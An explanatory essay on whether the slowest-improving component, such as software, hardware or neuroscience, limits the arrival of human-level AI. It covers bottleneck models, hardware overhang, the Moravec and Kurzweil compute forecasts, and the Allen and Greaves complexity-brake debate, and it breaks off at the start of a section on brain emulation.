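# Does the slowest component set the pace of progress toward human-level AI?

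## The bottleneck argument and the forms it takes

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly everything a person can do. Many forecasts of its arrival rely on a single fast trend, usually the falling price of computing. The forecaster estimates how much calculation a human brain performs, then extends the price trend to find the year when a machine of that power will be cheap. The bottleneck argument is a reply to such forecasts. AI needs chips, algorithms, data, electricity and perhaps an understanding of the brain, and these components improve at different speeds. Cheap chips are no use without a program to run on them. The slowest component therefore determines when human-level AI arrives, and a forecast that extrapolates the fastest one will be too early.

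This argument conflates claims about when the last missing piece will arrive, how quickly a total cost can fall, and how far one ingredient can substitute for another. Evidence that refutes one claim may not bear on the others. In all of them, the bottleneck is the component whose slow improvement limits the whole at a given time. A hard bottleneck caps the whole however much the other components improve, while a soft one slows it but can be partly offset by more of the other components.

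### Last arrival

If human-level AI needs every component on a fixed list, it arrives when the last component does. If the components arrive at dates T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, AI arrives at max(T₁, …, Tₙ). Anders Sandberg has used this rule in a simulation of when whole brain emulation, the running of a scanned brain on a computer, might become possible.

Under this rule, when arrival dates are uncertain, the expected date for AI can be later than the expected date for any single component. Suppose AI needs three components whose arrival dates are independent and follow a bell curve with a hypothetical mean of 2040 and standard deviation of 10 years. The expected date for AI is then about 2048.5, because a delay in any one of the three can delay AI. The chance that all three are ready by 2040 is only one in eight. With ten such components, the expected date is about 2055.

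If any one of the three components were enough, the arrival date would be the earliest of the three. The expected year would fall to about 2031.5, with a seven in eight chance of arrival by 2040. The forecast for each component is unchanged, so the seventeen-year difference comes entirely from requiring one component instead of all three.

Real disputes usually mix the two. A route is one complete way of reaching human-level AI, with its own list of required components. Copying a brain takes a very good scanner and a good deal of neuroscience, while a program that learns from text needs neither, though it does need the text. Each route is ready when its last component is, and AI arrives by whichever route is ready soonest:

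date of AI = minimum over routes of (maximum over that route's components)

In the example, adding a second route with three equally uncertain components moves the expected date up from 2048.5 to about 2044. An additional route can only make the overall date earlier, although each component added to a route can only delay that route. Establishing that a slow component is a bottleneck therefore also requires showing that every promising route needs it.

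The expected date also depends on whether the components advance independently. Booms and slumps in AI investment speed up or slow down chips, data and algorithms together. If the three dates in the example have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the expected date of the last one is about 2046 instead of 2048.5. If they are perfectly correlated, needing all three adds no delay.

### The slow part of a total

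The argument takes another form when every component already exists and the question is how fast the whole gets cheaper or quicker. Suppose a task costs 100 units. A fast-improving part accounts for 90 of them and halves in cost every two years. A slow-improving part accounts for the other 10 and gets 5% cheaper each year.

| Year | Fast part | Slow part | Total | Slow part's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
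| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 98% |
| 30 | 0.003 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.9% |

After twenty years, the fast part is 1,024 times cheaper, but the whole is only about 27 times cheaper. The slow part then makes up about 98% of the remaining cost, so making the fast part free would barely reduce the total. Amdahl's law, familiar to computer designers, applies the same arithmetic to running time.

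In this example, every component is present from the start. The total improves elevenfold in the first decade, which would seem to confirm a forecast extrapolated from the fast-improving part, but only by a factor of 2.4 in the second. The bottleneck also changes. At first the fast-improving part is by far the larger share of the total, so reducing it helps more. The slow part overtakes it only after seven or eight years. A component that hardly matters today can therefore set the pace later, simply because everything around it has improved.

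### Soft bottlenecks

A plentiful component can often replace a scarce one up to a point, which both forms so far rule out. A research group that is short of computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, and a group that is short of ideas can use its computers to try many poor ones. Each substitution tends to work less well the further the group takes it. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution (σ), which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies to AI research. The scarce input eventually caps output if σ is below 1, but not if σ is above 1.

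This form is the hardest to test because a shortage that people easily work around while output doubles may block further growth once output has grown a hundredfold.

### A model of how the slowest component takes over

A mathematical model of technology in general shows how a slow component might come to set the pace. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues presented it in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011). They wanted to explain why the costs of many products follow a power law, in which each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same fraction. Typically, the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th.

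The model treats a technology as n components, which may be physical parts or steps in a process. "Move a box across a room" could be one. A forklift does it at one cost and a conveyor belt at another. The component costs add up to the total. Components also interact, so that a change in one alters the cost of certain others. A component together with the ones it affects forms a cluster, and d is the number of components in the cluster. Improvement proceeds by blind trial:

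1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find its cluster.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise throw them all away.

The result is easy to derive for a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, a random draw has probability c of being lower, and a lower draw halves the cost on average. The expected gain per trial is therefore c × c/2, or c²/2. Success gets rarer as the cost falls, and over many trials the cost declines in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of trials, so doubling the trials halves the cost.

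Clusters make this harder, because d random draws now have to come out low together. The cost then falls as t raised to the power −α, with

α = 1/(γd)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component (it is 1 when all costs are equally likely). The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components, so a design with a thousand parts can improve as fast in the long run as one with ten, provided its clusters are no larger. If γd is 3, each doubling of trials cuts the cost to about 80% of its previous value, a rate often seen in real industries.

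So far every cluster has the same size. In real designs some components affect many others and some affect few, and this is where bottlenecks appear. A component can get cheaper through a trial that starts from it, or through a trial that starts from another component whose cluster includes it. In the long run the smallest cluster it belongs to gives it the best chance. Find that smallest size for each component, then take the component for which it is largest. Its value, which McNerney and colleagues call the design complexity and write d*, replaces d in the formula:

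α = 1/(γd*)

All the other components improve faster than this one, so their shares of the cost shrink until this component accounts for nearly all of it. The result is the same as in the table above, except that the model derives the component's slowness from how it is connected to other components, instead of assuming it as the table did.

The slowest components also affect how steadily costs fall. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied for slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. The total cost fell fairly steadily because an improvement in one of the four changed only part of the total. In another, a single component had a smallest cluster of four and the runner-up had two. The cost stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped sharply when a trial on the slowest component succeeded. After each drop, the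 runner-up mattered for a while, until the slowest component dominated again. In the long run, halving the cost requires about four times as many total trials in the steadier design and sixteen times as many in the design with a single slowest component.

For forecasting, the jumps may matter more than the rate. The same process will look stagnant to someone who fits a trend during a flat stretch and revolutionary to someone who fits one just after a drop.

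The model provides limited evidence. The 2009 preprint shows that coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors have cost curves close to power laws, which makes the power-law shape the model predicts plausible. It also proposes, but does not carry out, a sharper test, which is to map the interactions in real designs, compute d* and compare it with the historical rate of improvement. This test would be difficult because it is hard to measure γ on its own or to count an industry's attempts at improvement.

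### What happens when people work on the slow part

The obvious objection is that engineers do not pick components at random. McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than their random trials, and economic historians had already described how.

In *The Direction of Technological Change*, Rosenberg (1969) tried to explain why inventors attack one problem and leave another alone. The desire for profit does not explain this, because a firm gains from cutting any cost. Rosenberg argued that improving one part of an interdependent process exposes whatever now holds the process back, and that firms then work on "the most restrictive constraint".

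In the early 1890s, bicycle makers could shape the outside of a wheel hub quickly with a forming tool, but the conventional drills that cut the inside were too slow to keep up. They solved this with the oil-tube drill, which cools and lubricates its own cutting edge and had already been used by gunmakers on barrels. A new steel caused a larger upheaval in machine tools. Frederick W. Taylor and his associates showed it at the Paris Exposition of 1900, where it took heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet per minute, compared with a previous limit of about 20. Existing lathes could not stand the strain. Within a decade, manufacturers had redesigned the frames, drives and controls, and some of the new gear-changing devices went well beyond what the steel required.

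The historian Thomas Hughes called a component that lags behind the rest of an advancing system a "reverse salient", a military term for a dent in a battle line. In a 1985 American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he said he preferred this phrase to "bottleneck", which he found too rigid for a front that moves forward and back unevenly along its length. His example was the short-lived filament that held up Edison's entire lighting system. A lagging component can attract intense attention. According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes's history of electric power describes many inventors working separately on the same critical problems and often solving them at the same time.

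Inventors sometimes get past a bottleneck by replacing the component instead of improving it. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, describes how iron hulls and electric motors disturbed ships' magnetic compasses. Longer gun ranges then magnified the aiming errors that a bad reading caused. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and other inventors, funded by the naval arms race, had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

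The bottleneck argument partly holds in the random model, where focusing on the slow component lowers the cost but doesn't change the long-run rate of improvement. In a seven-component design, aiming every trial at the slow component gives it at most seven times as many trials as before. With the exponent of 1/4 from the jumpy simulation, this lowers the cost at any given time by a little under 40%. To change the rate, people have to use more knowledge in their search than a random draw contains, or alter the design so that the slow component is less entangled with the others or no longer needed. The oil-tube drill succeeded through borrowed knowledge, and the gyrocompass succeeded by replacing a component.

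*The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, by the economists Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter assumption, that a product is only as good as its worst-made element. If every part of a watch must fit every other, the number of possible points of failure grows with the square of the number of parts. By their formula, a watch with 100 parts has 5,050 such points, but dividing it into ten self-contained modules of ten parts each reduces the number to 550. They also describe rarer redesigns that start again from a simpler base. In their comparison, a propeller engine has 196 labelled parts in its patent drawings and yields 600 horsepower from 660 pounds, while Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine has about 50 and yields 2,187 horsepower from 950 pounds. Labels on a patent drawing are a crude count of complexity, but they show clearly enough that the jet was,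 in the terms used earlier, a new route with a shorter list.

These histories offer limited reassurance because they are mostly about successes. Rosenberg admits that historical examples prove nothing by themselves, and that the problems he describes had solutions within the reach of society at the time. His footnotes include a failure. Armourers in the sixteenth century had every reason to keep up with firearms, and they tried, but a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds even without the leg pieces, and by the middle of the next century infantry commonly wore a leather jerkin. Farmers, too, could see what limited their harvests, but many of the remedies weren't possible until genetics and soil chemistry had developed.

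The obstacle can also be legal rather than technical. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities, while Chicago had a single consolidated system. Hughes finds that British engineers were as capable as their rivals and knew what was wrong. He traces the problem to laws Parliament had been passing since 1882, which kept electricity supply within local government boundaries. The engineers' complaints did not change those boundaries. A slow component attracts effort, but the effort succeeds only if someone knows how to fix the component and is allowed to.

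### Why it matters which component comes last

Hughes's interview gives the example of early Apple Macintosh buyers, who had a fine machine but too little software to make full use of it. Something similar could happen on a far larger scale with human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what would follow.

They began with a forecast by several well-known AI researchers and commentators that processing power beyond that of the human brain will be inexpensive within a few decades. On this forecast, someone will then probably write the software within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. The software step is the weak one. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of the talk in which the two presented the paper, reports that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970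 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable leap in machine intelligence. Sandberg suspected a limit that money could not easily remove, because insights are rare, experiments have to finish before the next ones can begin, and 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. At least for software, this directly answers the hope that effort will flow to the slow part, though it rests on the record up to 2010, before the great expansion of neural networks.

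The two then asked how the outcome depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. If hardware comes last, researchers build the first human-level AI on the largest computer they can afford. They have little capacity left for more copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software comes last, computers have kept improving after they were good enough, and the world already has enough of them to run many copies of the new program. This situation is usually called a hardware overhang and defined, as in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone develops the software. The longer the software takes, the larger the overhang. If the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware is sufficient, the money that would once have run one copy runs 1,024.

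Salamon (2011), writing at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, also concluded that if software is the limit, the first human-level program may run far faster than human thought. This is because the program can move straight onto existing hardware.

On Sandberg's account, a slow start in software makes the transition later but also more sudden, with less warning and less time to make the systems safe. That is uncomfortable for people who make the bottleneck argument, because they usually want to calm expectations. Optimists about software should expect an earlier and more gradual transition. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He raised the idea of slowing chip progress to keep the overhang small, but asked who would want to do that.

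There are few historical cases to check the argument against. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger considered the related worry that hardware would keep improving during a ban on AI progress and AI would leap ahead once the ban ended. He looked for a precedent in other technologies and found none.

A more specific problem arises when hardware comes last. Sandberg assumed that a project that could barely afford the first human-level AI could not afford many copies of it. That holds if creating the system takes about as much computing as running it, but large language models take far more computing to train than to run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimated that if a model of this kind reached human-level performance, the hardware used to train it could run millions of copies at once. A large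 overhang would then appear even if hardware arrived last, and an early transition would not have to be gentle.

How much so many copies could accomplish depends on what is scarce once they exist. Sandberg listed seven possible main limits on how fast an intelligence could amplify itself, including investment, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware and the need to gather information by experiment. He asked which limit was the tightest and how anyone could find out. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* includes the list and argues that none of the seven would prevent such an explosion.

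## Hardware forecasts of human-level AI and the objection from software

In the early 1970s, most AI researchers thought their computers were fast enough. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote that existing machines could support human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student Hans Moravec was working on computer vision with a mainframe far too slow to judge depth from pairs of pictures in real time, and he concluded that human-level AI would need faster computers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes his three decades of estimating how much computing the brain does and when a machine could match it.

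Moravec first estimated, in 1974, that the brain performs about a trillion switching operations a second. Computers in AI laboratories performed a million. Transistor prices were falling a hundredfold per decade, and he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years by connecting a million single-chip computers. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the end of that decade, again gave ten years. Nobody paid for such a project. By the mid-1980s he was asking instead when ordinary price declines would put enough computing power within a researcher's budget.

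### From the retina to a date

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec stopped counting switches and compared work done. The retina is among the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue, and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in its later form:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
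2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
5. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

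In 1988 he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the figure tenfold.

The first four steps compare a piece of tissue with a program that does roughly the same job. The fifth step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, a thin sheet of edge detectors. Anders Sandberg objected to this assumption in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) because the retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His rough count of the signals passing between columns of cortical cells came to 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the result of a computation matters, not the number of switching events that go into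 it.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when playing chess, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which is the value needed to make the two figures agree, but nobody had measured that efficiency.

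Moravec extended the price trend to get a date. The capacity of computers had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. An AI program in 1998 could use about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings, ending around 2016 at the fastest rate, 2024 at the middle one and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

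Even large errors in the estimate for the brain change such a forecast little. If Sandberg was right and Moravec's figure was a hundred times too low, the date is only ten years later, at a doubling every 18 months. Assuming that AI arrives when the hardware does would cause a much bigger error.

### Why Moravec thought hardware set the pace

Moravec argued from the history of AI that computing power was the bottleneck. AI had disappointed for decades, and many of his colleagues took this as a sign that the programs were hard to write. He pointed out that their machines had hardly improved. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers used the gain to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. They moved from computers costing millions to workstations costing about $10,000, which still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power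 available to each program doubled yearly, and machines soon began to recognise speech and drive cross-country. In vision, he found that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples of vision, speech and chess came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. Those researchers had instead chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson said Moravec had given no reason to expect faster chips to help with these. He also asked why, if computing power set the pace, the field should not fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

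Moravec answered the second question with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would then have brain-level machines in year 20. If the funder kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on their computers, those ten would have brain-level machines in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because progress depends partly on luck, and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". Progress therefore also depends on a second component, human trial and error, which does not get cheaper as computing does.

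He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had far more computer power, but maintained that "under current circumstances" it was "the pacing factor for AI". That was a reasonable description of AI in 1998. But a forecast for the 2020s depended on computer power remaining the pacing factor for another quarter of a century, while it was expected to grow 200,000-fold.

### Kurzweil's two dates and Carlsmith's range

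The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected the hardware no later than Moravec did, because he thought the rate of improvement would itself keep rising. He called this the law of accelerating returns.

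Kurzweil gave separate dates for hardware and software, though critics often treat him as having predicted AI from hardware prices alone. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he expected $1,000 to buy enough computing to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, kept to roughly the same schedule, with machines matching human intelligence within a quarter of a century. He therefore already accepted that human-level AI has to wait for its last component. He disagreed with the sceptics about how long the software would take and where it would come from.

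Carlsmith (2020) returned to the estimate itself in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on advice from more than thirty experts. He compared four methods and gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The estimate depends enormously on how much detail that requires. The table shows how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it takes to work out when each of 100 billion neurons fires.

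| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network, which passes on its input if positive | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the neuron's electrical currents | 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |
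| Deep network trained to imitate a very detailed neuron model | 10 million FLOP every millisecond | about 10²¹ |

Carlsmith added the computation needed for signals between neurons to that needed for learning, and found a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹. He put little weight on estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs so much from the rest of the brain. Moravec's estimate of this kind, 10¹⁴, still falls within Carlsmith's range. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, or about twenty years of progress at one doubling every 18 months.

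### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers passed the 1988 figure of 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech passed it with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars, although robotics researchers could not use such machines. By 2020, as Carlsmith noted, a single V100 graphics processor could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and cost roughly $10,000. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a tenth of that power at that price by 2020 or 2030. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same unit, but a factor of ten is enough to cover the difference, so the forecast was very good for one made thirty-two years ahead.

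Human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. The programs of 2020 could label photographs and beat the best human players at Go, but none could do most office jobs, let alone housework. The software was still missing, as we would expect if the slowest component sets the pace.

The forecasts had also counted the wrong hardware, because the retina calculation estimates the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one takes much more. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec partly anticipated this, expecting factories to train programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots and then copy the results into every robot. But the date he forecast was for the cheap machine that would run the program.

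He also misjudged what people would pay. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to create one artificial human when ordinary humans were so inexpensive. But a trained program can be copied, and companies have been willing to spend far more on one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading language model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That much electricity would power roughly 14,000 human brains, at about 20 watts each, for their first twenty years.

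### Lanier's objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the hardware forecasts in *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000. He accepted that chips would keep improving and that a computer a million times faster might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he argued that software did not improve along with chips, and he called this the "Great Shame" of computer science.

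Lanier's main explanation was brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small incompatibility can stop a large program, and large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to replace. The problems that software has to handle also grow. His Edge essay describes a program that indexed the files on his laptop. It took an hour around 1990, but ten years later it had to run overnight on a far faster machine. Many calculations take more than twice as long when the data doubles, and hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read the disks. This is a small example of the slow part of a process coming to dominate the total time.

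Lanier's examples are mostly programs that people write line by line, and his criticisms of those are fair. He acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved, but gave little weight to the fact that such programs increasingly learned from examples. He also considered whether a neural network might become intelligent just by growing with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He rejects the idea in his Edge essay because, in every case he knew, the part of a system that changes quickly cannot change very much. For example, germs soon evolve resistance to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

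Something close to the possibility Lanier rejected did happen. From 2012, researchers got much better software by enlarging neural networks and training them on more data. They did need some of the "unforeseen intellectual achievements" that Lanier had said faster chips could not replace, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But he had also complained that AI was becoming a craft whose practitioners no longer cared how their programs worked. He meant this as a sign of failure, but it describes fairly well how the field later advanced.

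### The complexity brake

A more exact version of the objection appeared in October 2011 in *Technology Review*. Its authors were Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. Their target was Kurzweil's claim that a singularity, a point at which machine intelligence far outruns human intelligence, would arrive around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into premises, which can be condensed as follows:

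1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software can come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Science will not understand the brain well enough by 2045. It has barely begun, and progress is not accelerating.
4. Duplication will not work by then either, because even a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.
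5. Nor will anyone build an equivalent from scratch, because AI research is far from the goal and not improving exponentially.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Premises 3 and 5 rest on what Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it, so each advance is harder than the last. They thought neuroscience showed this clearly, since closer study of the brain kept revealing more variation. Breakthroughs in neuroscience also came at irregular intervals, unlike the steady doubling of chips.

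Premise 2 lists three routes, but elsewhere the article leaves only one. Allen and Greaves held that nobody could write the software without first gaining a deep scientific understanding of cognition. If so, every route contains the same slow component. The whole argument depends on this claim. As evidence that AI could not bypass that understanding, they cited the narrowness of existing programs. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in other games, and the best medical programs contained extensive information about the body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

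AI Impacts found too little in the article to support the two claims about speed. Allen and Greaves had no measure of how far brain science or AI had to go, or how fast either was progressing. Without such measures, saying that progress is slow and that much remains to be done cannot rule out human-level AI by a particular year.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title Allen had parodied. Kurzweil said he had written the book partly to answer the charge that "software is stuck in the mud".

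*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces the main passages of Kurzweil's reply, some of which defend the hardware trend. He argued that individual inventions are unpredictable but their combined effect can follow a smooth curve, much as a gas obeys simple laws although its molecules move at random. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew. This defence was sound on hardware, and the V100 supports it, but Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about software.

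His answer on software relied on the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome that specifies its initial design holds only tens of millions of bytes once repetitions are removed. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, and researchers need to understand those patterns. They could study types of neuron and the connections between modules, then use what they found to guide the design of AI.

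The genome does limit how long the initial design can be, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. The genome also doesn't contain what a person learns after birth. Kurzweil acknowledged the contribution of learning and observed that AI systems can learn as well. That brief remark anticipated the next fifteen years better than his plan to study the brain region by region. He also noted, without pursuing the point, that much AI research had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs similar tasks, which is a direct counterexample to the premise he was disputing.

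Another respondent, Cannon (2011), did deny the premise outright, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He was right to dispute that premise, although the route he had in mind, brain scanning, was the wrong one.

### What followed, and what AI owes to neuroscience

By 2026, AI systems were proving major open theorems and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The same model can do both, and can also explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance. Its developers set up a training process without first working out a scientific theory of cognition. Carlsmith says this process turns computing power and data into "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make".

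Some neuroscientists would object that AI researchers were drawing on an understanding of the brain all along. Zador and colleagues trace the major leaps in AI to brain research. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned their model into a machine that learned. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes images in layers, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used this idea in the convolutional networks that recognise pictures. On this account, the attention mechanism in transformers also draws on the way the cortex allocates its limited resources to the inputs that matter. If they are right, AI did depend on neuroscience, and Allen and Greaves were wrong only about how much of it was needed.

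The early part of this history is hard to dispute. But McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, and Hubel and Wiesel did their work on the visual cortex around 1960. These ideas were available half a century before Allen and Greaves wrote, so a later slowdown in neuroscience could not have held up the networks built on them. They are also a long way from a deep understanding of cognition. The link between transformers and the cortex is even looser, since it makes sense for any system with limited resources to select what matters. Zador and colleagues complain that engineers borrow loose metaphors from neuroscience instead of specific mechanisms. An earlier version of the paper, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, describes the two fields as "only loosely inter-connected".

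Their argument about the future gives Allen and Greaves more support. Zador and colleagues doubt that more computing power and data will fix three weaknesses in AI. It copes badly with the physical world, and in their view no robot can yet make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most systems also stop learning when training ends. Finally, they need far more energy and examples than a child does. The brain solves all three problems, so understanding it could still be necessary for the last part of human-level AI.

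That is possible, but the paper is also a proposal for a research programme, and its evidence shows what today's systems lack without showing that only neuroscience can supply it. Zador and colleagues report that learned controllers already guide legged robots across natural terrain and fly racing drones at champion level. They accept that current methods may keep producing gains, and they leave open whether these methods will stall in three years or in fifteen.

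The weakness with physical tasks would not have surprised Moravec. In 1998 he compared the growth of computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines have indeed matched people at theorem proving well before housework. But he expected the order to depend on how much computing power each ability needs, and a robot that cannot make an omelette does not obviously lack computing power.

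### The premise that failed

Allen and Greaves wrongly assumed that the software requires a prior scientific understanding of cognition. They had listed building from scratch as a route, but this assumption led them to rule it out. Their conclusion could still turn out to be true, because AI has yet to match people across nearly all tasks and 2045 is a long way off. But the reason would have to be different, such as a lasting failure with physical tasks.

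The form of the argument held up better. Hardware alone was not enough, and anyone who used Moravec's chart to predict the date of human-level AI would have been wrong in 2020. Kurzweil, who based his date on the later of his two components, has so far been more accurate about the date than about the method.

This form of argument leaves out that one component can help produce another. Both sides treated software as something people would have to work out while chips improved on their own schedule. Training used computing power to produce software, so some of the progress in chips carried over to the component that was supposed to be lagging. Hanson's distinction between fields limited by computing and fields limited by knowledge also became less sharp, because a program with enough computing power could acquire much of its knowledge from text.

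The complexity brake may still slow neuroscience. Neuroscientists have mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but Zador and colleagues note that such a map does not by itself yield behaviour, and they estimate that a working digital twin of the human brain is twenty years away. Allen and Greaves could have been right that brain science moves slowly and still wrong about AI, because AI got most of the way to their 2011 test cases without a matching advance in brain science.

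## Brain emulation and its three requirements

Whole brain emulation is one route to human-level AI that requires brain science. It means turning a detailed scan of a particular brain into a program that behaves much like the original. People who take it seriously agree with Allen and Greaves that a scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. Some of them have tried to calculate when this knowledge, the scanners and the computers will each be ready.

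In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match what a brain does, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not.

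Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would need to know how each kind of neuron and synapse (the junction between two neurons) responds to its inputs, but would not have to understand the brain as a whole. Running the model would produce the whole brain's behaviour, even if no one could explain it. This demands much less of neuroscience than the theory of cognition Allen and Greaves had in mind.

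### How much detail an emulation needs

Engineers who emulate an old computer copy the contents of its memory and the rules for changing them. They ignore the currents in its circuits, which affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain has a similar cut-off, below which fine detail does not affect the larger behaviour. Emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

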